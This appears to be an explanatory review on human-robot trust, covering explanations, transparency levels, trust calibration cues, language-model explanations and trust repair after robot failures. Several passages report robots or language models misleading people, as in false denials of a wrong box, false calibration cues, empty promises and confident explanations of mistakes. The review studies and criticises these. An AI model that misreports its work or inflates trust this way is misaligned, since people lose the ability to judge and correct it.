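| Rubble blocks both corridors, the lift is jammed and the storeroom is locked | Detour, 19 | Yes, but the explanation is longer than necessary |

The software starts from the person's model and tries changes until the robot's plan is the best one in the changed model. Four differences between the person's model and the robot's give only 16 combinations of changes, but 20 give more than a million, so the software first tries changes that affect the robot's plan or the plan the person expects.

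Corrections can also be about the robot itself. Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, has to tuck in its arm before it drives. Someone who doesn't know this may think tucking is a waste of time, and one correction is enough to explain it.

The smallest explanation can fail when the person learns something else. If the robot later mentions a new shortcut that costs 15, but not that its far end is flooded, the detour will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer explanation that remains valid whatever else the robot reveals. Several explanations may also be equally small, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people don't value them equally.

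In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study* (2018), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues had 27 people judge a simulated rescue robot's routes on 12 maps. Participants earned 50 points for correctly judging whether a route was the best available or merely workable, and could give up 5 points to see an explanation. Those who did usually judged correctly, even when the explanation showed only that the route would work. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust had increased. Explaining also saved effort, since the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 units and needed two or three corrections, while routes that people already expected had a cost of 16.

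However, every route in the experiment was workable and every correction was true. If the robot's map is wrong, the same method may find the smallest set of false corrections that makes a bad plan look good. A specific reason at least gives people something to check. A supervisor who saw a crew clear the back corridor that morning can correct the robot, but one who relies on the robot for information about the building can't.

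### Three levels of transparency

Jessie Chen and other US Army researchers proposed a broader scheme in 2014, the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The model has three levels of information that a robot can give to support this:

- **Level 1** is what the robot is doing: its current state, goals and plans.
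- **Level 2** is why: its reasoning and the constraints it has considered.
- **Level 3** is what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and any uncertainty.

The levels are independent, so a robot can report its confidence without explaining its reasoning.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several tests of the model. In one by Mercado and colleagues, a software agent recommended plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. People were best at accepting its good recommendations and rejecting its bad ones when they had all three levels of information. A replication separated uncertainty from the agent's other predictions, and people again performed best when they saw all the information.

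More information did not always help. In another experiment, people understood a simulated supply-carrying robot better when it displayed its predictions, but adding uncertainty did not improve their understanding further. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports that transparency raised trust only up to a point, and that adding uncertainty did not raise it further. This lack of added trust is no reason to leave uncertainty out, because uncertainty is meant to show people when to trust the agent less.

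### A scouting robot with a faulty camera

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested whether explanations help people judge a robot that is sometimes wrong. People searched eight buildings in each of three simulated missions. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The person then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to start the mission again.

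One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera and sometimes missed armed gunmen. Each version gave one of three kinds of message:

- **No explanation:** only the robot's verdict on the building.
- **Confidence:** the verdict and a percentage, such as 78% confident.
- **Sensor readings:** the verdict and what the chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected.

The analysis included 140 people recruited online, with 18 to 31 in each of the six groups. The table gives the averages. Trust in the robot's ability and felt understanding were measured on scales from 1 to 7.

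| | No explanation | Confidence | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty robot** | | | |
| Trust in its ability | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Felt understanding of its decisions | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| **Faultless robot** | | | |
| Trust in its ability | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
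| Felt understanding of its decisions | 5.82 | 5.53 | 6.27 |
| Correct decisions | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Missions completed | 77.4% | 94.7% | 91.7% |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure except the share of recommendations that people followed. They made no significant difference with the faultless robot.

The share of recommendations followed hides the most useful result. Wang and colleagues put the robot's error rate at 16.7%. Combining that figure with the averages gives an estimate of how often people followed the faulty robot when it was right and when it was wrong:

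| | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 78% | 57% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |
| Sensor readings | 91% | 33% |

These estimates assume that every group encountered errors at the same rate, although the rate may have differed for people who restarted a town. Even so, the explanations seem to have increased reliance when the robot was right and reduced it when the robot was wrong.

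The trust ratings are less reassuring. Without explanations, people rated the faultless robot 2.1 points higher than the faulty one. When the robots gave their confidence levels, the gap almost disappeared. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. That is plausible, since a robot that shows when it might be wrong deserves more trust than one that doesn't. But these ratings would give people little reason to choose the robot with the working camera for unsupervised work.

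People's feeling that they understand a robot is also a poor guide to whether they do. A confidence level doesn't reveal that the camera is broken, yet people who received one felt that they understood how the robot made decisions. People whose robot made no mistakes and explained nothing felt the same way. Sensor readings are more useful for diagnosis. If the camera detects no gunmen but the microphone picks up hostile voices, the person has a reason to suspect the camera.

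The confidence levels worked because the robot's other sensors sometimes contradicted the faulty camera, which lowered its confidence when it was wrong. If all the sensors had missed the danger, the robot would have been confident but wrong. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore recommend checking a robot's confidence estimates against its observed accuracy. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which, when the robot's camera was faulty, people given better explanations again made better decisions.

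### Cues that move trust the wrong way

A robot can also try to correct someone's trust directly with a trust calibration cue, a signal meant to raise trust that is too low or lower trust that is too high. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) tested spoken-style messages of this kind in an online search-and-rescue game. In each of ten rounds, a person and a simulated robot searched different parts of a building for targets that added or subtracted 100 points. The person then decided, without seeing the robot's results, whether to add them to the team's.

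A good robot gained points in every round, and a bad one lost points in every round. From the end of the third round, the good robot warned that it would not identify targets accurately in the next round, while the bad one apologised and promised to do better. After the first message, the number of people who accepted the good robot's results fell from 23 to 13, and the number who accepted the bad robot's rose from 10 to 18.

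Perkins and colleagues conclude that the cues shifted trust in the intended direction whatever the robot's performance. The cues changed what people did, but they were false, so they made calibration worse. They lowered trust in the good robot, which gained 300 points in the next round, and raised trust in the bad robot, which lost 100. People began to ignore the cues after two rounds, probably because they could compare them with the scores. Someone who can't see the results of a robot's work couldn't check the cues this way.

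The paper also proposes that a robot should sometimes accept distrust instead of trying to change it. A person may reject a robot's help because they are angry, distracted or frustrated, and reassurance could then add to their workload. The robot would predict the person's trust from its own successes and failures and from earlier cues. If it predicts high trust but the person acts distrustfully, it may infer that something else is the cause and "respect" the distrust.

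Perkins and colleagues have not tested this idea, and their results show how it could go wrong. A bad robot that has just apologised would expect people to trust it more. If people had learned to ignore its apologies, it might attribute their sensible distrust to a bad mood. To avoid this, it could check for mistakes it has overlooked, or ask what is wrong, before concluding that something else caused the distrust.

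### Explanations from language models

The robots above filled in sentence templates or chose from prepared messages. Language models can explain a robot's actions more flexibly, but they can also produce a fluent explanation for a mistake. A systematic review, *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), concludes that language models often make overtrust worse. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) notes that the models' explanations can be long enough to disrupt the interaction.

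In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a language model narrated a robot guide dog's movements in at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right". Two participants were blind or visually impaired, and ten were sighted and wore eye masks. The robot described either obstacles alone every three seconds, obstacles and its planned path every three seconds, or both every two seconds.

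People were significantly more satisfied when the robot described obstacles and its path every three seconds than when it did so every two. Trust was also higher (3.81 versus 3.49 out of 5), but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons. Sighted participants found the frequent updates excessive, while the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded.

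Both of those participants said they trusted the robot partly because it sounded definite. However, it sometimes announced turns that did not exist, and its object detector missed walls and beams that some people bumped into. The researchers did not compare trust after true and false announcements, so the experiment can't show whether people trusted the robot only when it was right. One sighted participant noticed a mismatch and was less satisfied with the comments.

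A confident tone is a particular problem with language models. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports earlier research which found that models rarely hedged and that their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. That research tested older models, but any robot's stated confidence should be checked against its accuracy. A designer could calculate the confidence from the sensors' track record and use the language model only to put it into words.

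The clearest recent evidence on how explanations affect trust in right and wrong answers comes from a study without robots. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave five groups of 25 people eight hard science and mathematics problems with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of explanation: the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

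| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |

The one-sided argument made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The full trace and the two-sided format produced the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, and about the same difference in acceptance between right and wrong answers, so the figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided format improved people's ability to tell them apart. The two-sided format had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences. But each percentage is based on only about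 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

People judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers but judged only 56% correctly, compared with 67% when they found the trace unhelpful. In the guide dog study, people who were more satisfied with the explanations also reported more trust, with a correlation of 0.95. Palod's results suggest that neither satisfaction nor reported trust can replace a test of whether people notice the robot's mistakes.

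Other studies of AI advice found similar results. In an experiment with 301 people described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations raised confidence in a language model's answers but didn't help people identify the correct ones. In research cited by *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the explanation formats they liked and trusted least. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

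### How much to say, and when

The inconsistencies that helped people question a language model, like the conflicting sensor readings from Wang's scouting robot, tend to appear when something is wrong. A robot should therefore prioritize information that differs between its good and bad decisions, such as a checked confidence level or a reading that contradicts its conclusion. A reason is most useful when the person can compare it with something they know.

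Adding one detail to an explanation can undo its benefit. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reviews a series of experiments in which a software agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy. When it gave a short reason, such as dense fog ahead, people evaluated its recommendations more critically and chose better routes. When it also gave the age of the information, such as one hour, people were about as complacent as those given no reason, yet they reported more trust than those given only the short reason. The age was hard to interpret because fog reported an hour ago may have cleared.

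The right amount of explanation also depends on the person. In a second RoboLeader experiment, where people could see information about both routes themselves, giving reasons seemed to harm the performance of people prone to complacency more than it helped anyone else. More detail can also take time to read. In the replication of Mercado's experiment, people made better decisions with the fullest display but responded more slowly. In another experiment in the review, information about sensor accuracy improved target identification but increased workload and decision time.

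An explanation has to arrive while the person can still use it. Wang's robot reported its confidence before the person entered the building, when they could still put on protective gear. In an emergency there may be no time for a full explanation. Nayyar (2020) notes that a talking guide robot could slow an evacuation, and that emergency workers learn to avoid conversation for this reason. An explanation that comes with bad news may also work slowly. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Robots Say No* that an explanation did not prevent the initial loss of trust when a robot in a firefighting game declined to help immediately, although it helped trust recover.

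*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when someone's trust is low, to counter undertrust without encouraging overtrust at other times. This makes sense if the person is rejecting good advice, but low trust may be correct, and a robot that argues its case could then talk the person out of a sensible doubt. The robot should first estimate how likely it is to be right about the decision at hand. For example, a robot arm reaching for a glass in glare could warn, before it closes its gripper, that it drops about half the glasses it tries to pick up in these conditions.

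## Can a robot regain trust after a failure?

If a robot arm drops a glass, its partner may start taking every glass before the arm can reach it. The arm could apologize, blame the glare, promise to be more careful or point out that the glass was already cracked. These are forms of trust repair, meaning words or actions intended to restore trust after a failure. They differ in whether they give the partner a reason to trust the arm with the next glass.

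### What each repair is meant to change

*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) links apologies, promises and denials to different beliefs. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) adds explanations to this list, which are supposed to work by informing people.

| Repair | Example after a dropped glass | Belief it is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
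| Apology, or expression of regret | "I'm sorry I dropped that." | What kind of teammate the robot is |
| Promise | "I'll hold the next one properly." | How the robot will act in future |
| Explanation | "Glare hid the rim from my camera." | Why the failure happened |
| Denial | "I held it properly. It was already cracked." | Who or what was to blame |

Researchers define apologies differently, so two studies of "apologies" may have tested quite different messages. Esterwood and Robert treat an apology as an expression of remorse, but Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021), in *Trust repair in human‑agent teams*, count regret, explanations and promises as possible parts of an apology.

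A robot's attempts to repair trust after a failure help only a little on average. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants, which compared repair attempts with saying nothing. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood considers the overall effect too small to be useful in practice. Results vary between studies, especially for denial. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that denying a mistake worked for a robot in a game, while *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which denial sometimes did worse than no repair.

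### Three failures in a row

A robot that is still learning a job will probably fail more than once. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023), 240 people took part and the robot made three mistakes. The researchers measured how trustworthy people thought the robot was, including their views of its ability, integrity and benevolence.

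No repair strategy fully restored people's overall opinion of the robot, or their opinion of its ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises restored its perceived benevolence about equally well, and denials did worst throughout. Much of this pattern is what well-calibrated people should report, because a robot that keeps making mistakes is less able than it first seemed, but its mistakes are not evidence that it means harm.

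Their other 2023 experiment examined why the same repair works on some people and not on others. In an online virtual warehouse, 400 people each loaded ten boxes. The robot picked each box, and the participant checked its serial number against a monitor, gaining a point for a correct decision and losing one for a mistake. In four of the five groups, the robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth attempts. It then apologised, promised to do better, denied the mistake or said nothing, depending on the group. In the fifth group, it made no mistakes.

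Participants first rated how capable they thought the robot was of having feelings and other conscious experiences. They also answered three questions about trust before and after each failure. The table shows how much less trust fell for each extra point on the conscious experience scale.

| Robot's response | Difference in trust change per extra point |
|---|---|
| Apology | 0.44 |
| Denial | 0.32 |
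| Silence | 0.15 (not statistically significant) |
| Promise | −0.01 (not statistically significant) |

Esterwood and Robert conclude that apologies and denials work better on people who think the robot can feel, perhaps because the robot seems more sincere to them. The evidence is good only for apologies, since the figure for denials does not differ significantly from the figure for silence. Designers could therefore make a robot seem to have feelings, but the researchers acknowledge that this may be deceptive.

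The denial in this experiment was also false. The robot insisted it had picked the correct box, although participants could see that the serial numbers didn't match.

### Saying sorry in a shooter game

Kox and colleagues tested regret and explanation separately. Their 66 participants, mostly students, walked back to a base camp in a video game while a virtual robot told them whether enemies were near. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. The robot's first advice was right. It then advised them to move forward because it had detected nobody, and an enemy attacked.

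The robot admitted to every participant that its advice had been wrong. It also told some that it was really sorry, some that it had been misled because the enemy had an ally's weapon, and some both. Participants rated the robot's competence, benevolence and integrity on an 11-item questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7. Average trust was 5.06 after the good advice, 4.01 after the attack and 4.44 after the message, so the robot regained about 40% of the lost trust.

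Trust recovered clearly only in the group that heard both regret and an explanation. Recovery was borderline with regret alone (p = 0.056) and not significant with an explanation alone or with neither. Kox and colleagues conclude that expressing regret was crucial, but the group that would hear both had already lost more trust during the attack than the groups that would hear only one, although everyone's experience had been the same up to then. With 14 to 18 people per group, this difference could easily be chance, and a group whose trust falls unusually far by chance will tend to recover more. The group that heard neither still finished with higher trust than the group that heard both.

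The messages made no significant difference to whether people said they would follow the robot's next advice. Average willingness fell from 6.09 before the attack to 4.43 afterwards. An average of 6.09 is impossible on the six-point scale the paper describes, so either the scale or the average must be a misprint.

Some participants said the explanation reassured them, while others became suspicious of a robot working at the limit of its abilities. Their suspicion was reasonable, because the explanation gave no sign that the robot would recognise the next enemy who carried an ally's weapon.

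### Four messages from a delivery robot

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) estimated how each message changes trust from one decision to the next. Participants played a hospital worker who counted medicines while robots delivered them. In each of 60 rounds, a robot offered to deliver to one room or several. The participant either sent it alone or drove it by remote control, then did the counting task.

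A robot working alone succeeded 75% of the time. Success earned 50 points, failure lost 100, and driving the robot earned 30. After each failure, the robot gave one of four messages:

- **Short explanation:** it had mixed up the room numbers, or had needed to recharge early.
- **Long explanation:** a smudge on its cameras had confused it, for example, and a staff member had since cleaned the lens.
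- **Apology and promise:** it was sorry and would make sure the mistake didn't happen again.
- **Denial:** it had made no mistake, because someone had given it the wrong room information or nobody was there to take the delivery.

The researchers used an input-output hidden Markov model, in which trust is either high or low and must be inferred from what the person does. One set of probabilities gives the chance that the person sends the robot alone at each level of trust. Another gives the chance that trust changes between rounds. This second set depends on the model's inputs, which are whether the person sent the robot, whether it succeeded and what it said, whereas in an ordinary hidden Markov model it is fixed. The fitting method alternates between estimating people's hidden trust and adjusting the probabilities to make their observed choices more likely.

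In the fitted model, people with high trust always sent the robot alone to a single room, and did so 91% of the time for several rooms. With low trust, the figures were 51% and 46%. Trust changed as follows:

| What happened | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 100% | 21% |
| Failed, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failed, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
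| Failed, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failed, denial | 88% | 0% |
| Person drove the robot | 14% | 0% |

A robot could use these figures to update its estimate of the person's trust during the job. If it starts with a 50% probability that trust is high, and the person sends it to several rooms, the probability rises to 66%. If it then fails, the probability falls to 58% after a denial, 52% after a long explanation and 46% after an apology and promise. When trust is probably low, the long explanation works better than denial, because denial never restores trust in this model.

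However, even the best message restores less trust than one success does. Someone with low trust sends the robot to a single room only about half the time, and can see it succeed only on those occasions. Based on these figures, they would take about 12 rounds on average to regain high trust if the robot denied its failures, and about 11 if it gave long explanations.

The estimates come from only 16 people. Even if they had sent the robot alone every time, it would have failed about 240 times, or 60 times per message, so small differences in the table could be chance. The robot also never stayed silent after a failure, so the experiment can't show that any message was better than none. Each round introduced a robot with a new name, so no robot had to keep its own promise.

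To check that the hidden state represented trust, the researchers asked participants after each round how much they trusted the robot, from 1 to 10. They averaged the answers and the model's estimates over three rounds at a time, then fitted a curve relating the two. On that curve, a rating of 3 corresponds to a 16% probability of high trust, 5 to 50% and 7 to 82%. The model's two states therefore correspond to low and high ratings. But the curve uses the median estimate at each rating, so it doesn't show how accurately the model estimates one person's trust.

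### Does earlier goodwill soften a failure?

Someone who has worked happily with a robot arm for a year may forgive it for breaking a glass more readily than someone who first used it this morning. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, explain this with "relationship equity", the goodwill that grows or shrinks with everything two teammates do for and to each other. A team with plenty of goodwill should withstand a failure easily, while a team with little should depend more on formal agreements, such as a rule that the arm asks before it moves a glass.

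The idea of equity comes from studies of couples, in which researchers plot a running total of positive minus negative behaviour. De Visser and colleagues suggest treating equity as the area under that line. Three kind acts followed by a rude one give running totals of 1, 2, 3 and 2, which add up to 8. If the rude act comes first, the totals are −1, 0, 1 and 2, which add up to 2. On this measure, an early failure does more damage than a late one, as in Desai's obstacle course.

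Most of the evidence is about people. In couples and human teams, the balance of positive and negative behaviour predicts satisfaction or performance. De Visser and colleagues did not test their model on human-robot teams and deliberately left open how to measure trust.

*Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* gives a more direct, though small, test. People worked with a robot that was reliable in one session and unreliable in another. After the unreliable session, trust averaged 3.06 among people who had the reliable session first and 2.31 among those who had the unreliable session first. The difference is in the predicted direction but not statistically significant, with 16 people in each order.

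A clear difference wouldn't prove that goodwill was responsible, either. In Guo and Yang's Beta model, a long record of success reduces the trust lost after a failure, without any goodwill. To separate the effects of goodwill and past success, researchers would have to vary a robot's friendliness while keeping its record the same. The Pepper study came close to this, and Pepper's friendly manner did not protect it from losing trust.

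### When trust should stay lower

A failure can show that people trusted the robot too much. For example, the arm's gripper may have worn so smooth that its human partner should now handle the wine glasses. If the arm's apology persuades the partner to leave the glasses to it again, the apology has restored trust but made the team worse off. Esterwood and Robert warn about this, and Esterwood advises that robots master a task before they try to repair trust in how they do it.

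The delivery experiment had this problem. Sending the robot alone earned an average of 12.5 points, while driving it earned 30. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to match that. Participants were told to maximise their points, so low trust was correct, although the score didn't count the effort of driving. The messages that kept trust high encouraged people to choose the option that earned fewer points on average.

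A better test of a repair is whether it gives people true information about how the robot will perform next time.

| Repair | What it can truthfully convey about the next attempt |
|---|---|
| Apology or regret | Little, except that the robot can detect its own failure |
| Promise | That success is now more likely, if something has changed |
| Explanation | Where the failure is likely to happen again |
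| Denial | That the robot's earlier success rate still applies, if the cause really was outside it |

By this test, many of the messages in these experiments were empty. The warehouse robot promised to do better but still picked the wrong box one time in three. The delivery robots gave long explanations that described repairs, but their success rate stayed at 75%. If other studies used similar scripts, trust repair may have a small average effect partly because people sensibly discount such messages.

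A robot's promise to do better is informative only if the robot makes it more often when it has fixed the problem than when it hasn't. Suppose the robot can fix the cause of half its failures. If it promises to do better after every failure, the chance that the problem is fixed is still 50% after a promise. If it promises after every real fix and, by mistake, after 10% of the other failures, that chance rises to 91%. Empty promises may also damage trust later, because research cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* found that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repairs.

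A robot may deny fault for a failure if the denial is true. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using denial to hide a robot's fault, but a robot that was given the wrong room number should say so. People may still find this uncomfortable to hear, since denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation did in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025).

People may read too much into a robot's apology. *Trust in Human Robot Interaction* asked 326 people about a guide robot that had made an error. They thought the robot more capable when it identified its mistake and said it intended to correct it, but only a plain apology made them more inclined to use it, even though the apology gave them no information about whether the robot would find its way next time.

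Compensation helps by reducing the harm a failure does. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly let its partner down, and compensation was the most effective repair. An arm that sweeps up the glass it broke is being useful, even if it is no better at holding the next one. If the arm can't improve, its partner can handle the glasses for now, an option Webb and Hunt include alongside repair.

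### What the robot must know first

Before choosing how to repair trust, a robot needs to know whether the person noticed the failure. It can't assume that every error lowers trust. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after a series of trials without errors and rose after the robot had given people false cues. If the arm chips a glass and the cook doesn't see it, the arm should report it. This will lower trust, but the cook can't allow for a weakness they don't know about.

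The robot also needs to know what the person blames for the failure. If the cook thinks the gripper is weak when the real cause was glare, an apology won't correct that belief, and the cook may keep taking over glasses that the robot could handle in good light. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot didn't follow a person's directions. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside causes and least when it blamed a lack of integrity. A robot that chose its explanation only to regain trust would therefore always blame outside causes, so it has to base its explanation on the true cause.

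Sometimes the person objects to the robot's decision. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) compared errors with deliberate choices in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*. Explaining an error restored people's view of their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a choice restored only their view of its ability. This held for both human and robot partners. A person may understand why the robot left them waiting and still think it was wrong, and a fuller explanation won't change their mind.

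Finally, the robot should count its failures and record their causes. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 90% of people were willing to let a robot try again after one failure, but only 63% after two. The study suggests that a robot should ask for confirmation or switch to a safer method after repeated errors. The arm could apologise and explain the glare after it first drops a glass. If it drops a second, it should leave the glasses to its partner until it has shown that it can hold one, perhaps by practising with a plastic goblet.

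## How can a robot learn what a person values and can do?

When a person and a robot arm clear a table together, the person may keep leaving a cast-iron pan where it is. They might want it there, have a bad wrist, or wrongly think it is still hot. To respond well, the robot needs to estimate what the person values, what they can and will do, and how reliable their judgement is.

### Inferring priorities from choices

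Inverse reinforcement learning infers which priorities would make a person's actions sensible. The Bayesian version updates the probability of each possible set of priorities after every choice the person makes.

Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, apply this method to a simulated search for gunmen. Before each building, a drone reports the chance that a gunman is inside. A robot adviser then recommends either going straight in or sending an armoured vehicle first, which prevents injury but takes time. The person makes the decision. In the model, they give a weight w to avoiding injury and 1 − w to saving time:

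value of going straight in = −w × chance of a gunman × cost of an injury

value of sending the vehicle = −(1 − w) × cost of the delay

Suppose an injury and a delay each count as a loss of 10 points, and the chance of a gunman is 50%. A cautious person who gives injury a weight of 0.8 and delay a weight of 0.2 expects to lose 4 points by going straight in and 2 by sending the vehicle. Someone who weights the two equally expects to lose 2.5 points by going straight in and 5 by sending the vehicle. If people usually but not always pick the better option, as in Chen's model of the table-clearing task, the cautious person sends the vehicle about 88% of the time and the other person about 8%.

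These figures apply when people decide for themselves. The model assumes that people follow the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust in it, and use their own judgement the rest of the time. The robot can therefore infer different things from the same choice, depending on the advice it gave beforehand. The table shows the updated probability for a robot that initially assigns equal probability to its partner being either of these two people.

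| Robot's advice | Person's choice | Person's trust | Probability that the person is the cautious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight in | Sends the vehicle | Any level below 1 | 92% |
| Send the vehicle | Sends the vehicle | 0.2 | 78% |
| Send the vehicle | Sends the vehicle | 0.6 | 60% |
| Send the vehicle | Sends the vehicle | 0.9 | 52% |

Refusing the robot's advice is strong evidence of the person's priorities, because in this model only their own judgement can explain it. Following the advice is much weaker evidence, and gets weaker the more the person trusts the robot, because they may just be going along with it.

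### When adopting someone's priorities helps

Bhat and Shi compared three robot advisers. The first did not learn the person's priorities and assumed they matched its own. The second learned the person's priorities and used them to predict trust and choices, but based its advice on its own priorities. The third learned the person's priorities and adopted them. Each participant searched 40 buildings with each robot and rated their trust in it after every building.

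In the first experiment, with 30 students, the robots started with an estimate based on earlier participants in the same task. In the second, with 24 students, they started by treating every possible weight as equally likely. The performance score combined the health and time left at the end, using the weights each person stated beforehand.

| | Does not learn | Learns but keeps its own priorities | Adopts the person's priorities |
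|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adopting people's priorities significantly raised trust only in the second experiment, where it also reduced workload and frustration. In the first, the robots had little to learn because they already had roughly the right priorities: the earlier participants were similar students who mostly cared more about health than time. Participants were less willing to rely in future on the robot that adopted their priorities than on the one that never learned (3.70 versus 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and Shi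 suggest that the robot's adjustments may have made it harder to predict.

In the second experiment, the two robots that did not adapt also had poor fixed priorities. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, an early report with 12 participants, that the even spread of starting weights also set these priorities. The average of that spread gives equal weight to health and time. With the numbers in the example above, a robot with equal weights would recommend going straight in unless a gunman was certain to be there, so it would keep recommending risks to people who wanted to avoid them.

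The result shows that adopting a person's priorities is better than keeping unsuitable ones. It does not show that robots should always adapt, since a good default may do just as well. The robot that never learned but started with a good estimate earned more trust (0.73) than the adopting robot that started without one (0.65), although different people rated them. Participants also stated their priorities on a slider before every mission, so a robot could have used those answers instead of inferring the priorities.

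Team performance didn't differ significantly between the robots in either experiment. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), which covers the same 24 people as the second experiment, suggests this was because participants could see the threat level and search times, and so made much the same decisions whatever the robot advised. If so, the adopting robot earned trust mainly by recommending what people were going to do anyway. But it also had information about likely threats that participants lacked, and its advice was most valuable when that information should have changed their minds. The average scores don't show whether people followed its advice then.

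Simulations in the same work suggest that mismatched priorities damage trust mainly when the task is dangerous. Matching priorities did not guarantee trust. When the simulated person and robot were both extremely cautious and threats were rare, trust was low because the person judged each recommendation by its outcome. Sending the vehicle to a building that turns out to be empty looks like a waste of time, even to someone who would have wanted it sent. Bhat and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot might do better with priorities somewhere between its own and those of a very cautious person.

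### When a limitation looks like a preference

A robot that infers a person's goals from their behaviour can get them wrong if it doesn't know what the person can do. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Getting to Know One Another*, using a shopping task in which only the person knew the list. The person could not pick up bottles of corrosive cleaner, and the robot could not pick up small sweets. Neither knew the other's limits at the start.

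Suppose the robot estimates a 50% chance that cleaner is on the list, and assumes that a person who needs cleaner and can lift it will reach for it on 60% of their turns. If the person ignores the cleaner on three turns, the robot's estimate falls to about 6%. But someone who can't lift the cleaner will ignore it whether or not they need it, so a robot that knows the person can't lift it should keep its estimate at 50%.

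Lee and colleagues built a planner that jointly estimates which items the team has collected, what the person wants, what the person can do, and what the person believes the robot can do. It treats an ability as the chance that an action succeeds and estimates that chance from counts of successes and failures, much as the Beta model does for trust. The shopping list changes every round, but the robot keeps its estimates of the person's abilities.

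The planner also gives the robot a reward for being understood correctly. For each action, it measures the overlap between the success rate the person expects and the true one. If the person expects the robot to pick a good yellow cup half the time, and it does so 80% of the time, the overlap is 0.5 for success plus 0.2 for failure, or 0.7. A perfect match scores 1. This reward encourages the robot to correct overestimates as well as underestimates. For example, it can hover over the sweets to show that it can't pick them up. The person can make a similar gesture over the cleaner.

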